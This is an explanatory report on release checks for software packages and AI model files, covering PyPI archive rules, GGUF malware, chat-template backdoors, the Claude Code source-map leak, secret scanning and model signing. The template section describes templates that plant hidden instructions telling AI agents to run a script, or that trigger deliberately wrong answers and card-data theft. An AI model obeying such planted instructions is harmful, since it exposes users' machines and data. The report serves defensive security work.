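Before PyPI introduced the rules, Larson downloaded the 15,000 most popular projects and tested them. Of these, 1,532 published no wheels. The results for the other 13,468 were:

| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| No problem | 13,460 |
| File missing from RECORD | 4 |
| RECORD and local headers don't match | 2 |
| Duplicate filenames | 2 |
| Other ZIP problems | 0 |

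Eight projects, about one in 1,700, had a problem. The fail-closed gate for model files would have blocked 7.4% of Qin and colleagues' sample, more than a hundred times the rate. The two kinds of check do different jobs, but the difference shows how little disruption a strict format rule can cause when nearly all publishers already comply.

The figure probably understates the problem for smaller projects. PyPI knew of more cases outside the top 15,000, and Larson set up a service that scanned new uploads to estimate how common such cases were. In the first weeks after the change, PyPI rejected more invalid files and sent emails about RECORD mismatches, but Larson saw no major disruption to popular packages.

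Not every strict rule causes so little disruption. A wheel's filename states which systems it runs on, and a file inside it called WHEEL is supposed to list the same systems. In January 2026, the developer konstin proposed in *Validate WHEEL file tags* (2026) that PyPI reject wheels in which the two disagree. Such wheels had made uv reinstall the same package repeatedly, and PyTorch's developers had recently published one by accident.

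A PyPI administrator found roughly 36,000 problematic uploads from the past year. The build tool maturin had produced 87% of them. Its developers had already fixed the fault, so most publishers only needed to update maturin. The solution was less obvious for others, some of whom had renamed their wheels by hand after building them. The administrators agreed that the code was fine but wanted a period of warnings before any rejections.

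One of them also pointed out that the maintainers of a project that publishes once a year may upload nothing during the warning period, receive no email, and learn of the rule only when PyPI refuses their release. The suggested remedy was an error message that links to a page of likely causes and fixes. The RECORD check would have the same problem, since its six-month warning period is shorter than many projects' release cycles.

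### Source distributions and the rules added since

Many projects also publish a source distribution, an archive of source code that the user's machine has to build before installing. These are normally compressed tar files. Tar has no central directory, so it can't list its files twice and contradict itself in the way ZIP does. But the original format limits the length of names and the size of files, and later versions get around this with extra entries placed just before the file that they describe. Two families of these extensions, pax and GNU, use different codes, and some archives mix them:

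```
x       pax entry with details of the next file
L       GNU entry with the long name of the next file
file    the file itself
```

Most programs apply both entries to the file. A program that strictly follows the pax standard doesn't recognise the code `L` and has to treat that entry as an ordinary file, so it applies the pax details to the wrong entry. If those details include a size, the program looks for the next header in the wrong place and may read different files from other programs after that point.

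The Python Packaging User Guide's *Source distribution format* requires source distributions to use the pax version of the tar format. According to Woodruff and others (2026), in *What would it look like to have a new archival format*, a discussion among packaging developers, a significant share of those on PyPI use GNU's version or a mixture. Some of these were made after the requirement came in. Nothing had enforced the requirement, but PyPI's archive rules now state that source distributions must be in pax format. They also forbid sparse files, which leave out long runs of zeros and store a map of where the remaining data belongs. A program that can't interpret the map may extract the wrong contents.

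In addition to the five rules from 2025, PyPI's page now lists invalid filenames, negative positions, duplicate extra metadata, and comments as grounds for rejecting a wheel. The ZIP end record can include a free-text comment, where an attacker can hide a fake end record that programs searching backwards may find. uv's 2025 patch refuses an archive if the comment looks like part of a ZIP file. PyPI rejects any wheel with a comment, because wheels don't need one.

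In late 2026, PyPI reported in *Stricter checks for uploaded distributions on PyPI* that it had added more checks for wheels and source distributions over the previous few months. It plans to add others so that uploads follow their specifications more closely. PyPI expects no effect on people who install packages. Publishers who get an error should check that they are using a supported version of Python and a build tool that follows the standards.

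### Why check at the repository?

Larson argues that the repository is the best place to enforce such rules. Python has many installers and packaging tools, run by different organisations with their own plans, so they can't easily change together. Fixing an ambiguity in a standard can take months of public discussion, during which attackers can read about the problem and users have no protection. Once PyPI adds a check, attackers have to turn to private repositories, which have fewer users and often can't be reached from the internet.

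Another advantage of checking uploads at PyPI is that the publisher sees the error and can rebuild the file before anybody depends on it. If a strict installer refuses a package that other installers accept, the user can't repair the package and is likely to blame the installer and switch to another one.

PyPI's maintainers don't know everyone who uses it or how, so a mistaken rule could break things they have never heard of. Larson therefore tested 15,000 projects first. A company with its own repository can ask its developers, but it has to set up the checks itself.

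Several things remain outside PyPI's protection:

- **Other package indexes.** PyPI's rules don't apply to a company's private index or any other third-party server. Astral strongly encourages people who use them to look for ambiguous archives there. In the packaging developers' discussion, one participant didn't want to police other indexes at all, since they exist to do things that PyPI can't or won't do. Another pointed out that some index providers have been slow to adopt new features.
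- **Files already published.** An upload check doesn't remove older files. The investigation in 2025 covered the two differences that affected uv, but each later rule raises the question again for files uploaded before it. PyPI now also refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, as PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains.
- **Archives inside archives.** The published rules concern the file that a publisher uploads. A PyTorch checkpoint inside a wheel is another ZIP file and can contain the same contradictions, much like the nested JAR files that fooled Spring Boot.
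- **Dependencies.** A wheel lists the other packages it needs in a metadata file, and PyPI separately publishes a list that it receives with the upload. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reported in April 2026 that PyPI never compares the two. An installer can therefore fetch a dependency that a scanner relying on PyPI's published list doesn't know about. PyPI put off the fix because it requires rewriting the upload process and going back over existing files.

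The last gap works the same way, although it doesn't involve the ZIP format. One fact is recorded twice, and the scanner uses one record while the installer uses the other.

### A stricter ZIP or a new format

Some packaging developers would rather replace ZIP and tar. Woodruff, who opened the discussion, doubts that a safe subset of the old formats would stay safe, because people keep finding new ways to make parsers disagree. A new format could store each fact only once, so no two copies could conflict. It would also protect users of other indexes, where nobody can enforce PyPI's rules.

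Opponents in the same discussion warn that users with older installers might silently stop receiving updates. Index providers would have to write their own software for the format, and some might never do it. Virus scanners couldn't open the new archives at first, so for a while a gate would get "unsupported format" for every package. One developer prefers to keep ZIP but have PyPI enforce a strict version of it from the first day, so that the makers of build tools have to get it right.

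Another participant objected that scanners should handle these contradictions. They argued that a tool for analysing malicious archives that misses them "is not doing what it claims", and that ordinary users shouldn't have to give up a familiar format to make scanning easier. The criticism of scanners is fair, but a scanner that detects a contradiction must still reject the file or guess which reading the installer will use, so somebody still has to enforce a strict rule.

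PyPI can enforce a strict rule only if its parser exposes everything the rule forbids. Python's `zipfile` and `tarfile` modules expose only the parts of an archive that their functions use. The code that checks an upload may therefore never receive data in a gap between two entries, or a tar extension that the module doesn't recognise. To reject all such files, PyPI would need lower-level parsers than Python now provides, and the participant who raised this thought that building them would be close to writing a new parser or two.

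## Malware in GGUF model files: bytes that no loader reads

A model file can also contain data that ordinary programs skip. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two models on the Hub with a Windows trojan attached after the weights. Both models loaded and answered questions normally, because the programs that run GGUF files do not read past the weights. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) adds that neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the files in Düzgün's tests.

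Publishing such a file takes no special access. Developers usually release a model's weights at full precision, and volunteers convert them into smaller GGUF files that fit on a home computer. Anyone who downloads one of these conversions has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on the Hub in April 2026.

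### The layout of GGUF and safetensors files

A GGUF file has five parts, in this order:

1. The header takes up 24 bytes. It contains the letters "GGUF", the version of the format, the number of tensors (blocks of weights) and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata describes the model. One entry usually holds the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives.
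3. The tensor table gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and offset, which is its distance from the start of the weights.
4. Padding fills the space up to the next multiple of 32 bytes, the default alignment according to Mintlify.
5. The weights come last, with more padding between tensors where necessary.

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, which run models on local machines, look up each tensor in the table and read only its bytes. They don't need to check whether the file continues after the last tensor, and they don't warn the user if it does.

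Safetensors has a simpler layout and a stricter loader. An 8-byte number gives the length of the header, the header lists where each tensor starts and ends, and the weights fill the rest of the file. According to the documentation on docs.rs, the tensors must cover that whole area without holes, to prevent files that are valid in two formats at once. The loader returns an error if the last tensor doesn't end exactly where the file ends, so a safetensors file with a program appended to it would not load.

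### Accounting for every byte

A release gate can apply the safetensors rule to GGUF files itself. Here is a tiny invented GGUF file with two tensors, A and B:

```
bytes     0-23      header
bytes    24-773     metadata
bytes   774-839     tensor table
                      A: 100 numbers of 4 bytes, offset 0
                      B: 256 numbers of 4 bytes, offset 416
bytes   840-863     padding
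bytes   864-1263    tensor A
bytes  1264-1279    padding
bytes  1280-2303    tensor B
```

The weights start at byte 864, the first multiple of 32 after the table. The gate adds each tensor's offset and length to that number:

```
end of A  =  864 +   0 +   400  =  1,264
end of B  =  864 + 416 + 1,024  =  2,304
file size                       =  2,304
unexplained bytes               =      0
```

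If an attacker appends a 5,000-byte program, the file grows to 7,304 bytes, but the table still puts the end of B at 2,304. The gate finds 5,000 unexplained bytes and blocks the file. If the file is shorter than 2,304 bytes, part of the weights is missing, and the gate should block it too.

A real check has to use the tensor that ends furthest into the file, which may not be the last one in the table. Some programs also pad the final tensor, so up to 31 zero bytes at the end are harmless. But a metadata entry can raise the alignment above 32, which could let an attacker make the padding big enough to hold a program. Requiring every padding byte to be zero prevents this.

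The subtraction works without identifying the extra bytes, which was useful against these two models. In one, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed any recognisable signature.

File size probably also helped the malware avoid detection. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that the platform's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the two models has nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at 4 bits each.

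### How to scan 2.56 petabytes

Düzgün's scan, done for the security research project Malspark, covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub on 26 November 2026. Faisal reports that 226,310 of them had GGUF files, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Downloading those files in one day would require a connection of about 30 GB per second.

A scan for appended data can avoid this because it needs only the start of each file and the file's size, which a server can report without sending the file. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes an earlier survey of chat templates that fetched about the first 20 MB of each GGUF file. Fetching that much from each of the 1.8 million files counted by Fogel and colleagues would take 36 terabytes, or 1.4% of 2.56 petabytes. Malspark's scan very likely used a similar shortcut. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*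 (2026) adds that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them.

If unusually long metadata pushes the end of the tensor table past the first 20 MB, a gate that uses this shortcut has to fetch more of the file before it can do the subtraction. Until then, its verdict is "incomplete".

The scan found five malicious models from two accounts:

| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | Method |
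|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Trojan after the weights, and a template that gets the user to start it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | Template with hidden instructions for AI agents |

The total is 2,428 downloads. The report's title calls them "victims", although its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody has established how many computers the malware infected.

Five repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000. The scan looked for suspicious templates and unexplained bytes, so it doesn't measure how much other malware the Hub contains. With attacks this rare, a byte check that failed one harmless repository in a thousand would block about 226 of them along with the two that contained the trojan. Only the two Mir2k models had a program after the weights, so the other three would need a different check.

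### A trojan first, its trigger later

The trojan in the Mir2k files can't start by itself, because a loader that ignores the extra bytes doesn't run them. The attacker therefore used the chat template to instruct the model to open every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. According to KIberblick, the trojan can steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

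The attacker uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, and replaced the templates on 26 November. Two kinds of check would have given different results:

| Date | State of the files | Template check | Byte check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 24 November | Trojan attached, clean template | Pass | Block |
| 26 November | Trojan attached, harmful template | Block, if it recognises the text | Block |

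A company that checked only the template, and only when it first approved the model, would have passed it. Anyone who then downloaded the model by name would have received the new version under the old approval. A gate should record its verdict under the file's hash. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so any change to the template changes the hash, and the new file has no verdict until the gate has scanned it.

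KIberblick recommends that teams record the version and hash of each file they check and distribute exactly that file. But a matching hash doesn't make a file safe. People who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November still have a trojan in their copy, though not the template that gets them to start it. A gate therefore also has to rescan old files when it gains a new check, because the earlier "clean" result covered only what the scanner could examine at the time.

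Rescanning alone would not have exposed the new templates on the Hub, because its scanners weren't built to examine them.

### What happened to the five models

By 28 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. The download counters had kept rising, and Faisal cites a total of 2,807 from a later check.

A copy of one timdedid model was still available on 29 November in the online library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by comparing the hash in Ollama's manifest with the one Malspark had published. This method finds only exact copies, so changing a single byte would have prevented a match.

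Malspark also released gguf-radar, an open-source tool that checks templates and unexplained bytes without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean GGUF file with the same weights. Rebuilding every file before release removes the need to decide whether the extra bytes are malicious, but the new file won't match the publisher's hash. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool, which was two days old, and advises people to read its code first and run it in isolation.

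### Harmful instructions in a chat template

The timdedid models had no trojan attached. Their template checked the user's latest message for the words "What is", probably one of the most common ways to begin a question. If it found them, it inserted a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The user would not see this text in the chat window. The attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

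Fogel and colleagues measured how well this method works. They tested 18 models under four conditions, with a clean or an altered template and with or without a trigger phrase in the question. Each condition had 500 factual questions. The altered template told the model to give plausible but wrong answers whenever the user asked it to answer precisely.

The altered template cut average accuracy from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present, but accuracy otherwise stayed within about two percentage points of normal. Testing on ordinary questions before a release is therefore unlikely to reveal the change unless a tester happens to use the phrase. The attack worked about equally well in the four programs the researchers used to run the models.

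The effect varied widely between models. Once triggered, Llama-3.1-70B answered almost every question wrongly, while Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. The researchers think models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but they haven't shown that this explains the difference. They also tested an agent that shops in a web browser. In all four trials that reached the checkout page, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three other trials, which never reached the checkout.

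The researchers uploaded several altered models to the Hub, and the scan of a representative one produced no warnings. They don't blame the individual scanners, since each covers the threat it was designed for. A chat template is plain text with ordinary programming logic, so it contains no virus signature or pickle. In release-check terms, the template was an unsupported format inside a file that was otherwise judged "clean".

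Hugging Face had known about the method since June 2025. After a week it told the researchers that the method was not a vulnerability in its system, and that it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. Users would then have to vet the template, which most of them don't know exists and which developers mostly regard as formatting.

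Several checks are possible, and each has a weakness:

- **Compare the template with the original developer's.** The researchers published a tool that does this and returns an error code on any difference. Many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a strict comparison would block those as well.
- **Search for suspicious logic.** The researchers suggest looking for a template that loops through the messages, tests the user's words and then adds a system instruction. This would have caught their own altered files. But an attacker can disguise the logic, and the Mir2k template, which added its instruction to every conversation, doesn't fit the pattern.
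- **Ignore the embedded template.** ThreatRoundup advises teams to run the model with a template they have reviewed themselves. This removes the problem for that team, but somebody has to maintain the template, and the wrong format can make a model perform badly.

An allowlist of templates looks like the best fit for a fail-closed gate. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in the Hub's 1.8 million GGUF files, and one organisation will use a small fraction of those. The organisation can review each template once, store its hash and hold any model whose template isn't on the list. The review work then grows with the number of templates, not models.

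### A model repository without a model

Safetensors and PyTorch models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file next to the weights. A strict check of a safetensors file won't detect a harmful template in that separate file, and other files in a repository can do more damage.

On 24 November 2026, three days before the Malspark report, JFrog described a campaign on the Hub that used such files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the case. A new account published a supposed Llama model whose configuration file, `config.json`, pointed the loading software to Python files in the same repository for the model's definition. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the setting that allows a repository's own code to run, those files ran before the software read any weights and stole passwords and access keys.

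This first repository also contained two malicious pickles, which PyTorch's restricted loading mode would have blocked. Five hours later, the account returned under another name with a repository that had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because there was no pickle to scan.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and tested the malware. The agent stole its own operator's keys in its first test run and posted them on the Hub, which is how the researchers learned about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

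A gate that looks only for weights would have found nothing to check in the second repository. If it treats that as a pass, it fails open to the simplest attack. It should instead list every file in the repository, including configuration, templates and scripts, and block any file that no check covers.

Attackers had used similar files earlier in the year. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model page from May, with a Python script that downloaded and ran password-stealing malware on Windows. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though The Hacker News (2026) reports suspicions that somebody had inflated the number. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with a similar script, several with "GGUF" in their names. A GGUF checker could have passed any model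 files in these repositories without checking the script.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is sensible, but it doesn't fully replace checking the files. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code despite the safeguard.

### Data that the byte check accepts

The byte check shows only that the file's own table accounts for all of its contents. An attacker who controls the table can pass the check by listing a program as an additional tensor, which would also satisfy the safetensors rule. GGUF also allows new metadata entries, so the attacker could put the program in one of those. A gate can limit both methods by comparing the tensor names and shapes with those the model's architecture requires, and by accepting only known metadata entries of a reasonable size.

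Data hidden in the weights is harder to detect. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the least significant bits of a model's weights, where changes hardly affect the results. The file size and tensor shapes stay the same. The Mir2k trojan was 11.47 MB, or about 92 million bits, so storing it in a model with nine billion parameters would require changing one bit in roughly 1% of them.

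A gate can detect such changes if it has the developer's hash for that exact file, but a volunteer's conversion has different bytes from the original release. To confirm that the weights are unaltered, someone would have to repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the results.

A program hidden in the weights does nothing until something extracts and starts it. In the Mir2k case, that was a command in the model's answers, but it could also be a Python file beside the model. Checks on templates and code can therefore stop the attack even though the gate cannot find the hidden program.

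## The Claude Code source map: a file the publisher did not mean to ship

A release gate can also protect the publisher. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of its coding tool, Claude Code, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. VentureBeat reported that the package included a 59.8 MB source map, a debugging file that Anthropic had meant to keep internal. Anyone could use this file to get the tool's source code, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files.

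The source map did nothing harmful on users' machines, so there was nothing for a malware scanner to flag. To catch it, a release check would have needed information about which files Anthropic intended to publish.

### What got out, and why

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the find on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, and within hours developers had copied the code to GitHub. Version 2.1.88 is no longer available on npm, according to The Hacker News (2026), but withdrawing it did not affect the copies. The Deep View's *Claude Code leak* adds that Anthropic later narrowed its takedown request to 96 copies. By then Shou's post had 33.2 million views.

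Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that it didn't expose the Claude models' weights either. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave the most direct account of the cause, which ITPro used as its title: *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. He added that the team had already improved the automation. A security researcher told Nolan that somebody seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards were in place but did not stop the file.

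Cherny didn't say which setting was wrong. Early reports blamed a bug in Bun, the software Anthropic uses to build Claude Code. Bun's creator replied that the bug had nothing to do with the leak, as AkitaOnRails (2026) reports. The leak could have happened without a bug, since Bun creates source maps by default, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

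People also disagree about how much damage the leak did. Some developers argued that it revealed little, because a determined reader could already work through the compressed program in every copy of Claude Code, though the leaked version also had the original names, comments and file structure. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes the product roadmap as the main loss, since the code contained dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not released. VentureBeat also found notes on an unreleased model, including a rate of false claims that had risen from 16.7% to about 30% between two versions.

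The leak may also harm users, because attackers can study the code for ways around Claude Code's permission prompts. A separate attack on the same day was more dangerous. For about three hours, npm carried malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code depends on, and anyone who installed Claude Code during that time may have received one.

### What a source map contains

Developers usually write large JavaScript programs as many separate files, often in TypeScript, a variant of the language with extra error checking. A build tool translates these files, joins them and "minifies" the result by removing comments and shortening names. This makes the program smaller, but error messages then refer to positions in one large file that is hard to read. A source map links each position in that file to the matching line in the original files.

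Here is a simplified source map for an invented program:

```
{
  "file":           "cli.js",
  "sources":        ["src/price.ts"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Don't announce before June
                      const monthlyPrice = 20;"],
  "names":          ["monthlyPrice"],
  "mappings":       (matching positions, in code)
}
```

The built program, `cli.js`, might contain only `const a=20;`. The map adds the original filename, the variable's real name and, in the optional `sourcesContent` field, the full source text, including comments. Without that field, the map reveals much less, but developers who have the source code can still use it for debugging.

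Accounts differ on how the Claude Code map exposed the source code. Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, a paper about preventing such leaks, writes that the map's `sourcesContent` field contained all of the source code. Axios and InfoQ report that the map pointed to a ZIP file on Anthropic's cloud storage. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* describes both, so both accounts may be correct. If the ZIP file was public, a check on the package could have stopped the link from being published, but anyone who found the file's address could still have downloaded it.

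A source map is plain text, and no part of it runs. At 59.8 MB, this one was below ClamAV's default limit of 100 MB per file, so ClamAV could have read the whole map and returned "clean". That result would have been correct, because ClamAV is built to detect malware. Even a gate that blocks every unfinished scan would have passed the file.

npm could not easily have refused it either, because some publishers include source maps on purpose to help their users find bugs. *Insecure Ingredients?*, a study of JavaScript on websites from December 2025, even objects to treating a public source map as a sign of poor security, and *Insecure Ingredients?* (2025) points out that a missing map may just mean outdated build tools. PyPI can reject a contradictory ZIP file without asking what the publisher wanted, but only the publisher knows whether a source map belongs in a release.

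### Exclusion lists and inclusion lists

Developers can control what npm puts in a package with an exclusion list, which names the files to leave out, or an inclusion list, which names the only files to ship. They write the exclusion list in a file called `.npmignore` or the inclusion list in the `files` field of `package.json`, the package's settings file. If a project has neither, npm packs nearly everything in the project folder.

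Suppose a project has four files: `package.json`, `README.md`, the program `cli.js` and a test, `test.js`. The developer wants to ship all of them except the test. Either of these lists does the job:

```
.npmignore        test.js
package.json      "files": ["cli.js"]
```

The second list doesn't need to mention `package.json` or `README.md`, because npm always includes them. Then someone changes a build setting, and the next build produces a fifth file, `cli.js.map`:

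| File | Meant to ship? | With the exclusion list | With the inclusion list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `package.json` | Yes | Ships | Ships |
| `README.md` | Yes | Ships | Ships |
| `cli.js` | Yes | Ships | Ships |
| `test.js` | No | Left out | Left out |
| `cli.js.map` | No | Ships | Left out |

The exclusion list was complete when the developer wrote it, but the build changed afterwards. Adding `*.map` to `.npmignore` would keep out this file and all later source maps, but not a debug log or a password file that appears later. A blocklist of dangerous pickle functions has the same weakness.

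An inclusion list can also omit a file the program needs. If a developer moves part of `cli.js` into a new file, `parser.js`, and forgets to list it, npm publishes a package that doesn't work. Users will soon report this error, though they wouldn't report a surplus file. The publisher can also catch it before release by installing the finished package on a clean machine and starting the program.

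The `files` field prevents accidental publication only if its entries are narrow. Many projects put everything they build into a `dist` folder and list only that folder, so npm ships whatever the build leaves there, including source maps.

### Making an unexpected file stop the release

npm also applies the `files` field silently. It doesn't report an error when it leaves a file out, or when a listed file doesn't exist. A fail-closed gate therefore needs a separate step that compares the finished package with a list that somebody has approved:

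```
approved list       contents of the package
package.json        package.json
README.md           README.md
cli.js              cli.js
                    cli.js.map       not approved: stop
```

The gate should stop the release if either column has a file that the other lacks. It can get the right-hand column from `npm pack --dry-run`, which lists what npm would pack without publishing anything. For a package with hundreds of files, the approved list can use patterns, as long as they are specific. For example, `dist/*.js` allows new program files but not source maps, which `dist/*` would allow along with any other file in that folder.

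Xie suggests running the comparison through `prepublishOnly`, a setting that makes npm run a script before it publishes and cancel the release if the script fails. This is convenient, but npm runs that script before it packs the files, so a later build step can still add a file after the comparison. It is safer to create the package with `npm pack`, check that archive, and then publish the same archive without packing again.

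Xie's tool, VibeGuard, looks for known kinds of unwanted file instead of comparing the package with an approved list. Its default policy blocks any source map with source code in `sourcesContent`, as well as private keys and other serious findings. In a test on eight small projects, the tool made the right decision every time. Seven of the projects had planted faults, including a replica of the Claude Code leak, and one had none. Xie built both the tool and the projects, so the result shows that VibeGuard detects the faults it was designed for but is weak evidence that it would detect others.

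Such a tool still has an advantage over a list of approved filenames because it examines the files' contents. If a developer pastes a password into `cli.js`, the filename check passes because `cli.js` is on the list.

### Passwords and keys in a release

Programs use secret keys to log in to other services, such as a cloud provider or an AI model's API, and developers sometimes leave one in a file they publish. Secret scanners search files for text that looks like a key. An npm package is an archive, like a wheel, but in compressed tar format, so a scanner that doesn't open archives can't properly check it.

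Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, has been able to open archives since version 8.27.0, according to release notes reproduced by Silent Install HQ. However, the user has to turn this option on, as LinuxLinks notes. The setting, `--max-archive-depth`, is 0 by default, so Gitleaks opens no archives. Someone who runs it on a finished package with the default settings will probably get no findings, whatever the package contains.

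TruffleHog, another popular scanner, opens a couple of dozen archive formats, and the example from its maker, Truffle Security, does this without an extra option. In 2024 a user complained on GitHub that TruffleHog opened archives from some sources but not others, with no setting to change this. Truffle Security's *Running the scanner* lists limits for an archive's size, its levels of nesting and the time spent extracting it. The guide gives no default values and doesn't cover whether TruffleHog reports an archive that exceeds a limit.

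The same guide describes a `--fail-verified` option, which makes TruffleHog return a nonzero exit code when it finds verified secrets. TruffleHog verifies a key by trying it on the service it belongs to. If the service doesn't answer, the key remains unverified, and a gate that relies on this option alone will pass it. Browsers had the same flaw when they accepted certificates they couldn't check. A gate should also block on unverified keys, even though some will be harmless examples.

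GitHub's secret scanning mainly searches the code that developers commit to a repository, and build output such as a source map is often not committed. GitHub, which owns npm, also scans public npm packages, but by then any key in them is already public.

A publisher can avoid most of these differences by unpacking the release completely and running the scanner on the resulting folder. If an archive won't open, the gate blocks the release. To test the setup, the publisher can put a fake key in an archive inside the package and see whether the gate finds it.

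### How common are leaked keys?

The best recent figures on exposed keys in AI software come from *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of apps on model hubs. These apps let visitors try a model in the browser, and anyone can read the code of the public ones. The three most common kinds of exposed key were RSA private keys (662 cases), keys for the Chinese cloud provider Aliyun (145) and keys for Hugging Face itself (125). The study covered roughly 939,000 apps on Hugging Face, so if all these keys were found there, they come to about one per thousand apps. Hugging Face already scans for such keys with TruffleHog, which missed these.

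In 2023 GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, found 56,866 occurrences of secrets in over five million releases on PyPI, the Python package index, according to SecurityWeek. The same secret can appear in many releases, so the number of distinct secrets was lower. The main cause was developers accidentally publishing files that an inclusion list would have kept out.

Ordinary websites also expose keys. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) tested ten million sites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a survey that found some 42,000 exposed keys in about five million web applications. That survey looked for 334 types of secret, which probably explains much of the difference.

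Unlike leaked source code, a leaked key can be made useless, but only if its owner cancels it. Withdrawing the release is not enough, because someone may already have copied the key. Many owners never cancel their leaked keys. When GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Secret scanners also recognise only text that looks like a key, so they miss plenty of other confidential material. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studied package names that AI models invent when they write code. Attackers can register such a name and wait for someone to install it, so the researchers planned to share their full list only with the people who could block the names. On 30 April 2026 they uploaded it to their public code repository by mistake. A secret scanner could not have distinguished it from any other list of words. The researchers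 noticed after 12 weeks and deleted the file in August, but it remained in the repository's history until November, and somebody else's public copy still contains it.

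## Model signing and package attestations: checking every file against a signed list

A publisher who checks a package against an approved list before release can also send the list to users, who can repeat the check on their own machines. If the list is signed, users can confirm that it is genuine. For AI models, a common format for signed lists is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Package repositories mostly use attestations, which are signed statements about where an individual file came from.

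### How OMS covers a whole model

A model is usually a folder of files. According to OpenSSF (2025), one OMS signature can cover the weights, the configuration files, the datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. It can therefore also cover a chat template in a separate file. The signing tool comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes how it works:

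1. The publisher's copy of the tool computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves it with the signature in a separate file, such as `model.sig`.
4. The user downloads the model and `model.sig`. The user's copy of the tool checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected signer.
5. It hashes the files on the user's disk, builds a second manifest and compares it with the signed one.

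The model passes if the files on disk are exactly those in the signed manifest and every hash matches.

Hashing is the slowest part because the tool must read the whole model. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* describes an option that splits large files into 1 GB pieces and hashes several at once. A 20 GB weights file then has 20 entries in the manifest instead of one. Unlike the antivirus scanners, which have size limits, this check covers every byte of the file, though it detects only changes, not malware.

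In step 3, the publisher can sign with an ordinary secret key or use Sigstore's method, which avoids long-term keys. In that method, the publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and gets a short-lived certificate for that identity. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, so publishers who watch the log can spot signatures they didn't make.

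In step 4, the user has to tell the tool whose signature to expect. Sigstore sensibly offers no default, because if the tool accepted any valid signature, an attacker could alter the model, sign it with their own account and pass the check.

### One extra Python file

Suppose a publisher signs a folder with three files, and an attacker who controls a download server adds a fourth:

```
signed manifest               files on disk
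config.json         3f...     config.json         3f...
model.safetensors   a9...     model.safetensors   a9...
run.py              7c...     run.py              7c...
                              json.py             not listed
```

The publisher's script, `run.py`, begins with `import json`, which normally loads a standard Python module. But when Python runs a script, it looks for modules in the script's own folder first. It finds the attacker's `json.py` there and runs it, even though all the signed files are unchanged.

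Whether a verifier notices depends on which list it goes through:

```
manifest only:
    for each file in the manifest:
        fail if the file is missing or its hash differs

both lists:
    fail if the names on disk and in the manifest differ
    for each file in the manifest:
        fail if its hash differs
```

| Change to the folder | Manifest only | Both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Altered `model.safetensors` | Fail | Fail |
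| Deleted `config.json` | Fail | Fail |
| Added `json.py` | Pass | Fail |

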